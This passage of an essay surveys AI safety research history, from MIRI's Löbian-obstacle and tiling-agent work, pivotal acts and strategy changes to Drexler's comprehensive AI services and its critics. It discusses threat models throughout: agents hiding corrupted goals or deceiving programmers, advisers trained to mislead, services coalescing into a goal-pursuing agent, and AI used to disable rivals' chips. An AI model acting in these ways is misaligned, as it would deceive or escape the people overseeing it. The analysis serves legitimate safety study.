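4. □L → □P, because □L implies □□L by the third fact.
5. □L → P, from line 4 and the assumption that □P → P.
6. L, because line 5 is exactly what L is equivalent to.
7. □L, from line 6 and the first fact.
8. P, from lines 5 and 7.

If the parent's theory contained □P → P for every P, it would therefore prove every P, including 0 = 1 and the claim that any given action is safe. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

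A parent can trust a child that uses a weaker theory, but this works for only finitely many generations. If the parent's theory assumes that everything T proves is true, the parent can trust a child that uses T. That child must then give its own child a still weaker theory. *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* adds that each weakening loses real mathematical ability. Its example is a game in which a player cuts heads off a hydra that grows new ones. For any particular height of hydra, ordinary arithmetic can prove that the player always wins. It can't prove this for all heights at once, but the stronger theory can.

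Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two technical solutions. In one, an agent using any theory in an endless chain can trust the next theory as long as a certain number does not encode a contradiction in set theory. The chain never runs out if set theory is consistent, but its first theory proves that set theory is inconsistent, which is a strange thing for a reliable agent to believe. The other adds an unknown number *k* to the theory. The parent can trust the child if *k* is above zero, and *k* falls by one with each generation. Mathematicians outside the theory can see that *k* may be as large as they like, but it is unclear what an agent using the theory should take *k* to mean.

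In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) tried a weaker notion of provability and found that giving a second agent general permission to act was harder than approving a single action. The problem extends beyond agents that reason by formal proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, including ones that economists use in game theory, become inconsistent once agents can form self-referential sentences. It proposes two logics that avoid this.

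Preserving an agent's goals through self-modification was urgent for people who expected a single self-improving agent, because nobody else would be able to catch its mistakes. Suppose an agent rewrites itself 1,000 times, and each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting its goals. The chance that its goals survive is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. With 10,000 rewrites, it is about 0.005%. If the corrupted agent hides the change or likes its new goals, the error is permanent. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that such a system's effect on the world depends entirely on whether its first version reasoned correctly about changing itself.

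In a world of many limited systems, engineers can test a new version, compare it with older ones and withdraw it if it goes wrong, without having to prove anything about every action it might take. They would still need some version of that proof if AI systems came to design their successors faster than people could inspect them, even if a dozen companies were doing this at once.

Critics also objected that programmers routinely prove useful facts about software, although no method can do this for every program. This is a good reason to doubt that Löb's theorem would stop a practical project, but it is not a complete reply. As Soares and Fallenstein noted, checking that a drone obeys a list of rules is much easier than checking an artificial general that has to run a war. They conceded that the obstacle might look like an artefact of formal logic and that practical agents would reason with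 probabilities, but they kept studying it because similar paradoxes had turned up in early probabilistic logics.

### Where other agents came in

The agenda also considered other agents. Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2014 result by Mihály Bárász and five co-authors, in which Löb's theorem helps two programs cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. A stable outcome between such programs is called a program equilibrium.

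If two programs each cooperate when they can prove that the other will, both cooperate rather than waiting forever for each other. Let C be the statement that both cooperate. If there is a proof of C, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and C is true. The programs' shared theory can prove this reasoning, which has the form □C → C. By Löb's theorem, the theory then proves C, so both programs cooperate. Assuming the theory proves nothing false, an opponent can't exploit either program, because each cooperates only after proving that the opponent will.

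Earlier program equilibria relied on checking whether the two programs were identical, which fails if one has an extra space in its code. The proof-based version works even when the programs are written differently, and mathematicians later extended it to programs with limited time to search for proofs. This is multi-agent theory, and AIs in a market could use it if they could read one another's code. But Soares and Fallenstein wrote in a footnote that "Game theory informs, but does not define, this area of research", and they were mainly interested in this work as a clue to the right theory of counterfactuals.

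Reflective oracles came from a similar difficulty with world-models. Solomonoff induction considers every computable environment but is not itself computable, so none of the environments it considers can contain another reasoner as powerful as itself. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, called this "a pretty fundamental flaw", because the real world does contain such reasoners. (AIXI is a version of Solomonoff induction that also chooses actions.)

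A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what a program will probably do, even if the program can consult the same device. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random with equal odds, which makes the probability of each output exactly one half. In theory, such an oracle lets several ideal agents model one another as equals without contradiction. Their choices then form a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

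A few years later, the agenda also covered agents that might arise inside the ideal agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019; earlier version online 2018) surveyed the obstacles an agent faces when it is part of its environment and has to reason about itself as one more physical object. It rearranged the agenda into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and a new category called subsystem alignment. This new category covers the risk that an agent searching for good plans or predictions may find some that contain a goal-pursuing process, which may work against the agent as a whole. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists starting to pay attention to this problem as one of the year's more significant changes.

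By 2018, researchers at MIRI no longer took it for granted that a single powerful system would be unified. Even their biggest technical success, logical induction, had something like a society inside it. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published this method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements in 2016. The algorithm sets its probabilities like market prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The traders are a mathematical device, and nobody at MIRI was proposing to govern an economy of AIs. The agents in MIRI's research were nearly all copies, successors, ideal opponents or parts of one mind.

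### Pivotal acts

The agenda was about how to build an aligned agent, and the "pivotal act" was the corresponding idea about what to do with it. Yudkowsky uses the term for an action with a very large and lasting good effect, which in practice usually means preventing anyone else from building a misaligned superintelligence. His stock example, which he did not recommend, is an AI that destroys the world's specialised computer chips.

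People at MIRI came to recommend choosing whichever sufficient act would be easiest to align an AI to perform. An AI that carries out one well-defined task needs less understanding of human values than the kind Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004, which would govern the future on humanity's behalf. It can also stop when the task is finished. Corrigibility and low impact are useful here because they describe a system that does one enormous thing and otherwise leaves the world alone. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* accordingly listed "task-directed AGI" among the topics it planned to write about.

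The plan for a pivotal act rests on two beliefs. One is that a single misaligned superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone, so aligning only the first superintelligence is no use. The other is that the leading project will briefly be able to do something its rivals can't prevent. A pivotal act therefore needs a decisive strategic advantage, at least for one purpose, but it need not create a permanent singleton.

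If several projects are close together, the second belief is false and the plan becomes very dangerous. A laboratory that intends to disable all its competitors gives them and their governments a strong reason to attack first. An act that overrides every major power also seems unlikely to be very limited. Someone who expects many comparable AIs would be more inclined to look for an agreement that the others could accept.

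### Why MIRI chose these problems

Soares and Fallenstein said they chose problems that were "tractable, uncrowded, focused" and unsafe to leave to early AI systems. By "focused" they meant useful for aligning systems in particular, not just for making them more capable. They left out software verification because plenty of people already worked on it. None of these criteria requires a unified optimiser, but the one about early AI systems comes straight from the idea of an intelligence explosion. They expected smarter-than-human systems to do much of the later research. People therefore had to solve whatever was necessary to make the first such system trustworthy, because no research problem is safe to hand to an agent with an incentive to deceive its programmers.

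MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper on Vingean reflection, makes the link even more explicit. The abstract starts from AI systems improving themselves until they far surpass people, and calls it "vitally important" that the result of an intelligence explosion be aligned.

Another reason the subject was abstract was that nobody knew what an AGI would look like. MIRI's web page for the agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explains the focus on formal theory by saying that "little is known about the design or implementation details" of superintelligent systems. MIRI's *New paper*, which compares several agendas, says the principle behind Agent Foundations is to start with the "least well-understood" long-term problems.

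Results seem to have come where the problems were most tractable. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, graded progress in each area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). The table shows his grades, with the earlier predictions in brackets.

| Area | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalised induction | 5 (3) | 5 (5) |
| Decision theory | 3 (3) | 3 (3) |
| Vingean reflection | 3 (3) | 4 (1) |
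| Error tolerance | 1 (3) | 1 (3) |
| Value specification | 1 (1) | 2 (3) |

The organisation gave these grades to its own work, on a loose scale. Still, the best results came in logical uncertainty, which would matter under any picture of AGI. Error tolerance, where the fear of an unstoppable agent is most obvious, got the lowest grade in both years. Picturing a unified optimiser helped put corrigibility and self-trust on the list, and I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion made them seem urgent, but progress depended on which problems were mathematically tractable.

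### What became of the programme

In 2016 MIRI decided to spend "about half of our time" on a second agenda, about making machine-learning systems safe, in case advanced AI arrived fairly soon and resembled existing systems. MIRI (2016) expected five researchers, including Jessica Taylor and Andrew Critch, to work mainly on this agenda.

MIRI cut back this work in 2017, saying it had found the problems "less obviously tractable" than those on its other agendas. The researchers working on it also left for other projects, which may have mattered just as much. By then, senior staff thought AGI would probably come sooner than they had previously believed, partly because the Go program AlphaGo had beaten top human players without any great conceptual breakthrough. They started a new, mostly secret line of research that involved much more programming. One aim was to find "entirely new low-level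 foundations for optimization" that would be easier to align than neural networks.

MIRI had enough money for the research at that point. It raised about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total, and roughly 42% of it came in cryptocurrency. Donors who had profited from the cryptocurrency boom could pay for research that no company had a commercial reason to fund. But in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the new research had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether the cause was the execution, the theory or the difficulty of the subject. Work on agent foundations had continued alongside it, including a theory of how to reason when none of one's hypotheses is exactly true.

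MIRI then gave up on technical research as its main route to safety. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* puts policy and public communication ahead of research, with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away. The update also cites the unexpectedly good public reception of warnings about extinction. An enforced halt would serve much the same purpose as a pivotal act, but governments would carry it out and they would not need an aligned AGI.

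In June 2024 the agent foundations team left MIRI. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results in time. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, abramdemski (2024) wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

MIRI's leaders still expected a superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, and they had not adopted the society picture. Over about a decade, much the same fear had led them to work on mathematical logic, then programming, then diplomacy. Their changing estimates of how much time was left, and of what might work in that time, explain these moves much better than any change in how they pictured AGI.

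The team's members planned to continue as independent researchers, and some of the old questions have survived. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to tiling with agents that maximise expected utility and don't need formal proofs. It builds on Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the paper's definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two may be different agents or the same agent at different times.

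Their first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, meaning its response to every possible observation. If the agent's reward depends only on its behaviour and not on how it thinks, it never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. Any such policy is only as good as one that produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because an agent that has already chosen every future action is not really trusting a later self to work anything out.

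A second theorem allows the agent to choose one action at a time. It also assumes that the agent never gets stuck with choices that look best one by one but add up to a bad policy, an assumption the paper calls "bold and unjustifiable". So the Löbian obstacle is gone from this version of the problem, but there is still no good explanation of why an agent should trust its own future reasoning.

The paper applies the same definition of trust to people and AI. A human trusts an AI if they would not want to change its decisions, which is one way to state the alignment problem. An AI trusts a human if it would not want to interfere with the human's decisions, including a decision to switch it off, and this covers a large part of corrigibility. Neither application requires the AI to be the only powerful one.

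Other researchers have taken up self-improvement now that language models can help build better ones. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats Löb's theorem as ruling out full certification of a successor, and settles for approximate trust over a limited period. This guarantee is much weaker than the one Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were looking for, but an engineer could conceivably check it.

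## What did Drexler's comprehensive AI services propose instead?

MIRI's agenda was about agents, which choose actions and carry them out. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubted that advanced AI had to work this way, and distinguished agents from tools in a 2012 critique of MIRI. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea to his 2011 discussions with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

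*Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky's definitions, in which tool AIs and agent AIs both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity P, given a data set D. A tool AI then describes that action to its user, along with the action's likely intermediate effects and some alternatives that would also score well. An agent AI carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it plans a route but does not drive the car. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of asking an AI to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans. One is to kill everyone, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A tool AI would let a person see both plans and reject the first, but an agent AI might start on that one before anyone could reject it.

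Karnofsky's tool could still be one enormous planner that knows how to do everything. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed breaking up the planner too. He had co-written the paper on agoric markets thirty years earlier and now worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as did Bostrom. The report grew out of documents he had shared with AI safety researchers since December 2016. Its main claim is that people could get everything they wanted from AGI without building any single system that was an AGI. The general ability would belong to a growing collection of services, including services that develop new ones.

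Drexler called this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In a 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he explained that "comprehensive" in CAIS corresponds to "general" in AGI. He wanted a different term because people who say "AGI" usually mean an agent.

### Improvement without a self-improver

Drexler agreed with Good and Yudkowsky that AI could speed up its own development, perhaps explosively. His argument for this is short:

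1. Advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks, a piece at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that nobody has automated yet are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all of AI research.

The first step is an assumption about how far AI will go, and someone who rejects it has no reason to worry about superintelligence. Drexler's more unusual claim is that AI technology can improve itself without any particular system rewriting itself. AI research consists of jobs such as inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. These jobs are only loosely connected, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. A better training algorithm can produce a better system for designing chips, and better chips make the next round of training cheaper.

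Some evidence already supported this picture. By 2017, researchers had used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, to design parts of neural networks. Drexler also recalled a senior person at DeepMind telling him that choosing the settings for a training run would require human judgement. DeepMind then published a method that did this better than people. He conceded that people still had to define the options for these automated searches, and would for some time.

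These examples show that separate tools can do parts of the research, but not that they can do all of it, including deciding what to work on next. Drexler treats management and resource allocation as further services. He may be right, but a service that decides what all the others should work on looks rather like the planner he wanted to do without.

CAIS also leaves some room for a singleton. Drexler thought that fast progress based on one organisation's private tools could put it far enough ahead of everyone else to give it a decisive strategic advantage. A company or government could therefore end up in charge of the world by using AI services, without a unified optimiser. Drexler rejected the idea that what improves, what acts and what wins must all be one machine.

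### What makes a service bounded

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. The task is limited in time, resources and scope. A self-driving car is an agent that also provides a service, so CAIS can include many agents. Development services produce these agents, most of which do one kind of job.

Drexler separates two abilities that people usually treat as one when they talk about intelligence: learning quickly, as a child does, and already being able to solve hard problems, as an expert is. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories would still be an expert. Humans have both abilities, but AI developers can train a system and then release a fixed version that learns nothing more. They can test that version thoroughly before anyone uses it, which is much harder with a system that keeps changing itself.

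Separating them also makes learning faster. If *N* cars pool their experience, they gather a given amount of it in 1/*N* of the time that one car would need. If the developers correct each new kind of error promptly after it first occurs, any particular car has at most about a 1/*N* chance of being the one that encounters it, whereas a car that learned only from its own driving would have to make every mistake itself.

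Handling a huge range of requests requires a way to match each one to the right service. Drexler suggests representing both tasks and services as long lists of numbers, as neural networks already do with words and images, so that similar tasks lie close together in an abstract space. Each request would go to the nearest suitable service. Each service would cover a region of the space, and the service that builds new services would fill any gaps. A user might see a single assistant even though thousands of systems were doing the work.

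The safety argument depends on these limits. Bostrom had argued for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as survival, more resources and protection from having their goals changed. Drexler recalls Minsky's example of a machine whose goal is to play the best possible game of chess, which could have a reason to turn everything it can reach into chess-playing machinery. But this reasoning applies to goals that stretch indefinitely into the future. A program that has to translate one sentence within a second gains nothing from acquiring more resources.

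Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, Drexler points out, an extremely intelligent system can have the goal of translating one sentence. Optimising a system harder may even make it safer, provided that its developers penalise it for the computing it uses and for its side effects. Just as a car built for racing is bad at carrying forty passengers, a translator under strong pressure to use little computing will not use any to think about world domination.

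That seems right for a sentence, but it is less clear for a job like "increase this company's sales over the next five years", which leaves plenty of time to acquire resources even though it also has a deadline and a budget. So a lot depends on whether people can break big jobs into small ones without losing what made the big jobs valuable.

### Translating a book and designing a bridge

Translation is Drexler's favourite example of a task that could use superintelligence without needing an agent. A good translator of chemistry textbooks should know chemistry, and a good translator of novels should understand why people lie to each other. An ideal system would know practically everything about the world, yet it would only take in one string of text, return another, and stop. Developers don't have to define translation formally, because the training examples and scoring method make the task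 clear enough.

The translation example shows that broad knowledge doesn't have to come with broad goals. But translation is an easy case because it involves almost no planning. Engineering design is harder, because a useful design system has to model the physical world, make plans and explain them to people. Drexler admits that this is the same combination of abilities that usually worries people about superintelligence. He splits the work into stages, roughly as human engineers do.

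| Stage | What the AI services do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Turn speech, sketches and old designs into a rough concept | Say what they want |
| Specification | Turn the concept into formal requirements and limits | Revise their aims as problems come up |
| Design | Generate candidates, simulate them and score them | Usually nothing |
| Screening | Compare the best designs and report their risks | Choose one, or reject them all |
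| Use | Monitor the result and collect experience for later designs | Ask for changes |

Suppose a town asks for a cheap footbridge. The specification service asks whether the bridge must stay open during floods, and the design service then tests a hundred thousand bridges in simulation. The council looks at three of them, one of which costs half as much as the others but closes for two weeks every winter. The council chooses among the three because the choice depends on what the townspeople care about, not on engineering.

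None of the services has the job of getting a bridge built, so bribing the council wouldn't help any of them do its task. But the design stage is still a very powerful search, and searches find loopholes even in narrow technical tasks. The evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to build an oscillator built a radio instead. Drexler proposes that other services criticise the designs and look for perverse consequences, and that people check the results. This should catch many mistakes, but it works only if the critics understand the design about as well as the system that produced it.

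He treats medical research the same way. Soares had worried that a superintelligence with the goal of curing cancer might kidnap test subjects. Drexler replies that cancer research consists of many jobs, including modelling cells, running experiments, reviewing proposals and allocating money, and that the law already requires human oversight of many of them. He finds it hard to imagine developers training one generic system to do them all.

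### Where people decide

Drexler's proposal doesn't require people to approve every step. He distinguishes participating in research, guiding it and monitoring it. Participation can slow research because the next step has to wait for a person. Guidance means setting aims and judging results, and monitoring means looking for signs of trouble, so both can take place outside the fast loop in which AI tools improve other AI tools. He thought basic research could run almost unattended, since a new training algorithm has no effect on the world until someone uses it. Applications would need much more human attention, but finding out what people want is part of making a good product anyway.

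Drexler accepts that competition forces people to hand over fast, "tactical" decisions, such as launching defensive missiles, where a person would be too slow. He argues that people can keep making strategic decisions because there is usually time to think, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. American nuclear strategy, for example, took decades to develop even though it allows for a response within minutes. In the 2018 talk he imagined a commander asking for plans with different trade-offs between military effect, civilian deaths and international opinion. He thought people at that level would not want to give up their power.

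But an adviser can take over a decision by manipulating the person who makes it. Drexler proposes changing what developers reward. Suppose a piece of advice is worth *v* if the client follows it and nothing otherwise, and the client follows it with probability *p*. An adviser that developers optimise for results will maximise

*p* × *v*

Suppose developers score advice by the plan's value multiplied by the probability that the client follows it. An honest account of a plan worth 10 that persuades the client half the time scores 5. A misleading pitch for a plan worth 8 that persuades the client 90% of the time scores 7.2, so the adviser learns to mislead. If the developers score the advice only by how well it would work if followed, the honest account scores 10 and the misleading pitch scores 8, and the adviser gains nothing by being more persuasive.

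This solves one problem neatly and improves on Karnofsky's tool, whose friendly summary might have been written to persuade the user. It still requires a reliable estimate of *v* and developers who want their systems to give honest advice. Drexler expected many developers to prefer popular advice, since systems that tell people what they like to hear may win more customers.

### A system of agents need not be an agent

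Drexler says the case that all the services together amount to one huge agent, even if each is harmless, is "extraordinarily weak". He says informal discussions of AI safety widely assumed that they do.

The usual starting point is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which says that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions must act as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Drexler notes that these conditions are easy to meet. A system that never does anything meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because it has no chance to be inconsistent. A service can therefore be perfectly rational in this technical sense without having any ambitions.

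The theorem also applies to one agent at a time. Putting rational agents together doesn't guarantee a rational whole, as the majority vote in the democratic world state showed. The same thing can happen with AI services. Suppose three of them evaluate bridge designs A, B and C, and each has its own utility function:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First service | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second service | 0 | 2 | 1 |
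| Third service | 1 | 0 | 2 |

These are again the rankings of the three blocs of voters (ABC, BCA and CAB). A majority therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so no utility function fits the system as a whole.

Adding up the numbers instead of voting gives an arbitrary result, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. With the current numbers, each design gets 3, so the system is indifferent. If the first service's numbers were 20, 10 and 0, its own choices would stay the same, but the totals would be 21, 12 and 3, and A would win. This is what Drexler means when he says there is no canonical way to combine utilities across agents. He adds that rational agents can end up with an outcome they all like less than some alternative, as when both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

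The voting example also shows that whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the bridge. If A and B face each other first and the winner then faces C, C wins. Starting with B against C makes A the winner, and starting with C against A makes B the winner. That is good if a person sets the order, but if another service does, the system may behave much more like an agent than the vote suggests.

Drexler also has a simpler objection to modelling a group of AI systems as a single agent. Doing so ignores a client's ability to ask one system to criticise another, or to take a question to a competitor. Some of the services could also be fixed functions, which can't negotiate.

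These arguments refute the claim that a group of agents must act as one, but they don't show that it won't. If the three services always deferred to the first one, the group would have a utility function, and services that can communicate might reach a bargain with much the same effect. Drexler thought people could prevent harmful bargains by keeping the services diverse and limiting what they know about one another.

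### A forecast and a recommendation

Drexler said CAIS was both a prediction and a plan. In 2019, developers were building separate systems to translate, recognise faces and play Go, and he predicted that the same approach could extend to superintelligent services. He also recommended that developers stick to this approach deliberately, perhaps by following written guidelines. He thought it fortunate that the prediction and the plan coincided, because developers are more likely to accept safety advice that doesn't slow them down.

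Drexler predicts that superintelligent services will arrive before AGI agents, or could easily do so, and that the world will therefore have these services available when the first dangerous agent appears. He argues that AGI agents would offer "no compelling value" once services can do the same work. But he thinks people want to realise the dream of AGI so much that they will probably build such agents anyway unless somebody actively prevents them.

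Drexler also recommends how the world should use these services. He imagines them competing to design attacks and defences, followed by a large deployment of security systems, with enough surveillance to detect dangerous physical capabilities and enough force to stop them. A world prepared like this might live safely alongside superintelligent agents that don't share human values. He acknowledges that the sketch raises more questions than it answers. One is who would run the security systems, since an authority able to block every serious threat would be close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

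If services come first but people then combine them carelessly, the description could be true even though the recommendation is hopeless. Developers might also prefer general agents from the start. Then the recommendation might still be wise but would no longer be easy to follow.

### The risks that remain

Drexler devotes a chapter to the dangers of his own model. The most direct danger is that comprehensive services include, by definition, the service of building an unaligned AGI agent. Better services make such an agent easier for anyone to build, and he sees "no bright line" between a safe set of services and an unsafe agent.

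People can also misuse services that work as intended. A criminal or an army could use a brilliant planner as well as anyone else. Even without malice, a service that is useful to one person may threaten another person's job, business or privacy. Other services would harm the people who enjoy them. Drexler's example is XiaoIce, a chatbot that forms emotional relationships with its users and is trained partly to keep conversations going as long as possible. He doubted that these problems had purely technical solutions, because people's legitimate interests may conflict.

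The last risk is that a group of services might come to behave like an agent without anyone designing it to. Services that attract more users and resources will spread, and this selection could eventually favour systems that pursue their own growth, much as evolution produced goal-directed animals from simpler ancestors. People might also create such an agent on purpose. Drexler describes a learning system with full internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. This objective sounds like an ordinary business goal but has no natural stopping point. The system could bet against a company's shares and then spread false news or crash a power grid.

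Drexler also expected ordinary harms such as accidents, crime and unemployment to arrive sooner than people thought, because automated research would speed everything up.

### A different list of problems

CAIS leads to a research agenda quite unlike MIRI's of 2014. The table sets the main problems side by side.

| Subject | Picturing a unified optimiser | Picturing AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Specify values that are safe for a system with power over everything | Limit each task's scope, duration, resources and side effects |
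| Human judgement | Get the agent to learn and adopt human values | Train a separate model to predict what people would approve of |
| Improvement | Prove that successors keep the original goals | Build systems from parts that people can test and replace |
| Loss of control | Make the agent accept correction and shutdown | Prevent people from misusing services that work |
| Many systems | Understand copies, successors and ideal opponents | Find out when connected services start to act like an agent |

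Drexler was most hopeful about the second row. News, novels, court records and advice columns describe what people do and how others react, so a system could learn from them what people tend to approve of. Developers could improve it by inviting the public to fool it with difficult cases. In the 2018 talk, he described other systems using such a model before they act, to predict what people would think if a certain thing happened. The model would only make predictions, so it would have no plan of its own to protect, and developers could test it separately from the systems that used it.

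However, an approval model can assess only the consequences that somebody has predicted. It could approve a plan that would poison a river if nobody had predicted the poisoning. People also disagree about what is acceptable. Drexler thought the criteria might be fairly simple for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks that affect society broadly, where the old problem of specifying human values comes back.

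Research on structured development would study how to combine components safely, how far to automate AI research itself, and what might tempt developers to ignore safety guidelines. Research on misuse has more to do with policing and politics than with mathematics. The 2014 agenda includes very little of either, since a superintelligence that nobody can control is equally dangerous whatever its builders intend.

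Drexler wanted the older research to continue. Some useful services will be agents that plan and act in the world, and work on utility functions could help show which tasks are safe to give them. He thought the older research was needed most for the problem in the last row, because finding out when a collection of services might turn into an agent requires a good theory of agents. Nobody has a sharp definition of an agent, so researchers would have to look for the conditions that produce one without being able to say exactly when they had found one.

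## Did the services model survive criticism, and did it change research?

Most of Drexler's early critics agreed with him about the near future but doubted that AI would keep taking the form of services. Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), was broadly sympathetic to the claim that AI services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who published a summary of the report that January, also expected services to come first.

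### Agents against tools

The oldest objection predates the report. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay about proposals like Karnofsky's, the writer Gwern argued that an AI that acts will beat one that only advises, because the adviser has to wait for a person. Suppose people account for a share *h* of the time a process takes, and AI makes the rest of it *s* times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

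1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

However large *s* gets, this never exceeds 1/*h*. If a trader accounts for half the delay in each decision, a firm can at most double its speed by improving its software. The person may also add little. Human partners used to improve the play of chess programs, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games between human-computer teams, even mistakes as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

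This weakens Drexler's position less than Karnofsky's, because Drexler never wanted people to approve every step. A council can spend two weeks choosing a footbridge that takes months to build, but missile defence decisions can't wait that long, and Drexler accepted that machines would make them. The cases in between are harder. Peter McCluskey, whom Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), considered a project to cure cancer in which people check each subtask before the AI services start on it. He guessed that the checking might delay a cure by hours to months. He wasn't sure that this delay would push people towards a general agent, but he found the example unsettling.

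Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which examples to study, how long to think about each one and when to look something up will learn more from the same data and computing power. An agent can also match a tool by only answering questions, so with enough experience to learn when acting helps, it should never do worse than a tool.

When a reader raised this argument, Shah answered that some services could improve the others, so AI could keep getting smarter without any of it being a general agent. That limited point seems right, since a translator can choose which sentences to practise on without having any aims beyond translation. Shah still sided with Gwern overall because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services.

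### One system or many specialists

Ngo thought Drexler faced a dilemma because powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

His example was the essay he was writing. He had formed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas from conversations and reading, kept revising it as he wrote, and had to keep it in mind most of the time. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. People also use most of the same mental faculties for most of their work. If many services need those faculties too, it is probably more efficient to build one system that has them all.

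Ngo objected to having people decide what an AGI's parts are, though not to its having many parts. Drexler wanted each service to do a known task, but training may divide up the work in ways nobody would think of or even understand. Each lobe of the human brain does something useful, but calling the lobes "services" would not make a person safer.

The recent history of AI supported Ngo's view. Shah pointed out that systems trained end to end, on a whole task at once, had already overtaken more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. Drexler replied by email that the efficiency of a single agent is an illusion created by putting all the machinery in an opaque box and forgetting about it. He was right that the machinery has to exist either way, but this doesn't really answer the objection that training may organise it better than people can.

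The correspondence left Shah with two separate questions. One is whether future systems will be modular and easy to inspect, or integrated and opaque. The other is whether an integrated system will have the long-term goals that make agents dangerous. Shah expected integrated systems to gradually replace modular ones as computing power and data increased. He thought they might well still specialise in bounded tasks and never search for long-term plans, but he worried that training could produce a goal-pursuing process inside one of them. Much of Drexler's safety case could therefore hold even if he was wrong about architecture.

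The hardest service to keep bounded is the one that coordinates all the others. Ngo thought it would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out and monitor complex plans. He guessed that Drexler would divide this coordinator into smaller services too, but it is unclear whether the divided version could compete.

Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the process. Once a chief executive can't improve on the AI's strategy or how other AIs carry it out, the company has little reason to keep the executive, and somebody may tell the combined system to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than the other threats under discussion.

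### Agents that come later

Drexler hoped that superintelligent services would give people time to build strong defences before the first dangerous agent appeared. Wei Dai, who also writes about AI safety, asked Shah where this period of "unopposed preparation" was supposed to come from. As soon as a good planning service existed, somebody could connect it to a service that carries out plans, give both internet access, and have something very like an AGI agent. Strict limits on the planner wouldn't necessarily help, because a plan to cure cancer on time and within budget could still involve killing everyone.

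Shah replied that existing training methods all produced systems that optimise over a limited period, so it was unclear how anyone would build one that plans over decades. He also thought that a separate planner is safer because people can read the plan before it is carried out, which they can't do with a single opaque agent. Wei Dai had already pointed out that someone in a hurry could skip this review. In the end Shah agreed that the question was crucial and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

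McCluskey suggested that the organisations with the best planning services would restrict access to them. This requires fairly responsible organisations to be well ahead of everyone else. McCluskey thought this plausible, but also one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis. The assumption is odd in Drexler's analysis because it resembles the one behind MIRI's plans, in which a careful project needed a lead over its rivals.

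### How large the services get

Hanson was friendlier to Drexler than the other critics were. He compared those critics with Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to end with a few enormous firms running everything. Economists have studied at length why firms make some things themselves and buy others. Firms tend to benefit from making something in-house when the work needs close coordination with the rest of the firm or is hard to specify in a useful contract. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson thought AI safety researchers were ignoring this history, along with the history of programmers who underestimated how much structure large software needs.

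He also suggested that anyone worried about a few giant AI firms start with the things that already make technology firms large, such as patent pools, the fixed cost of complying with regulations, and taxes on trade between firms that don't apply to trade within them.

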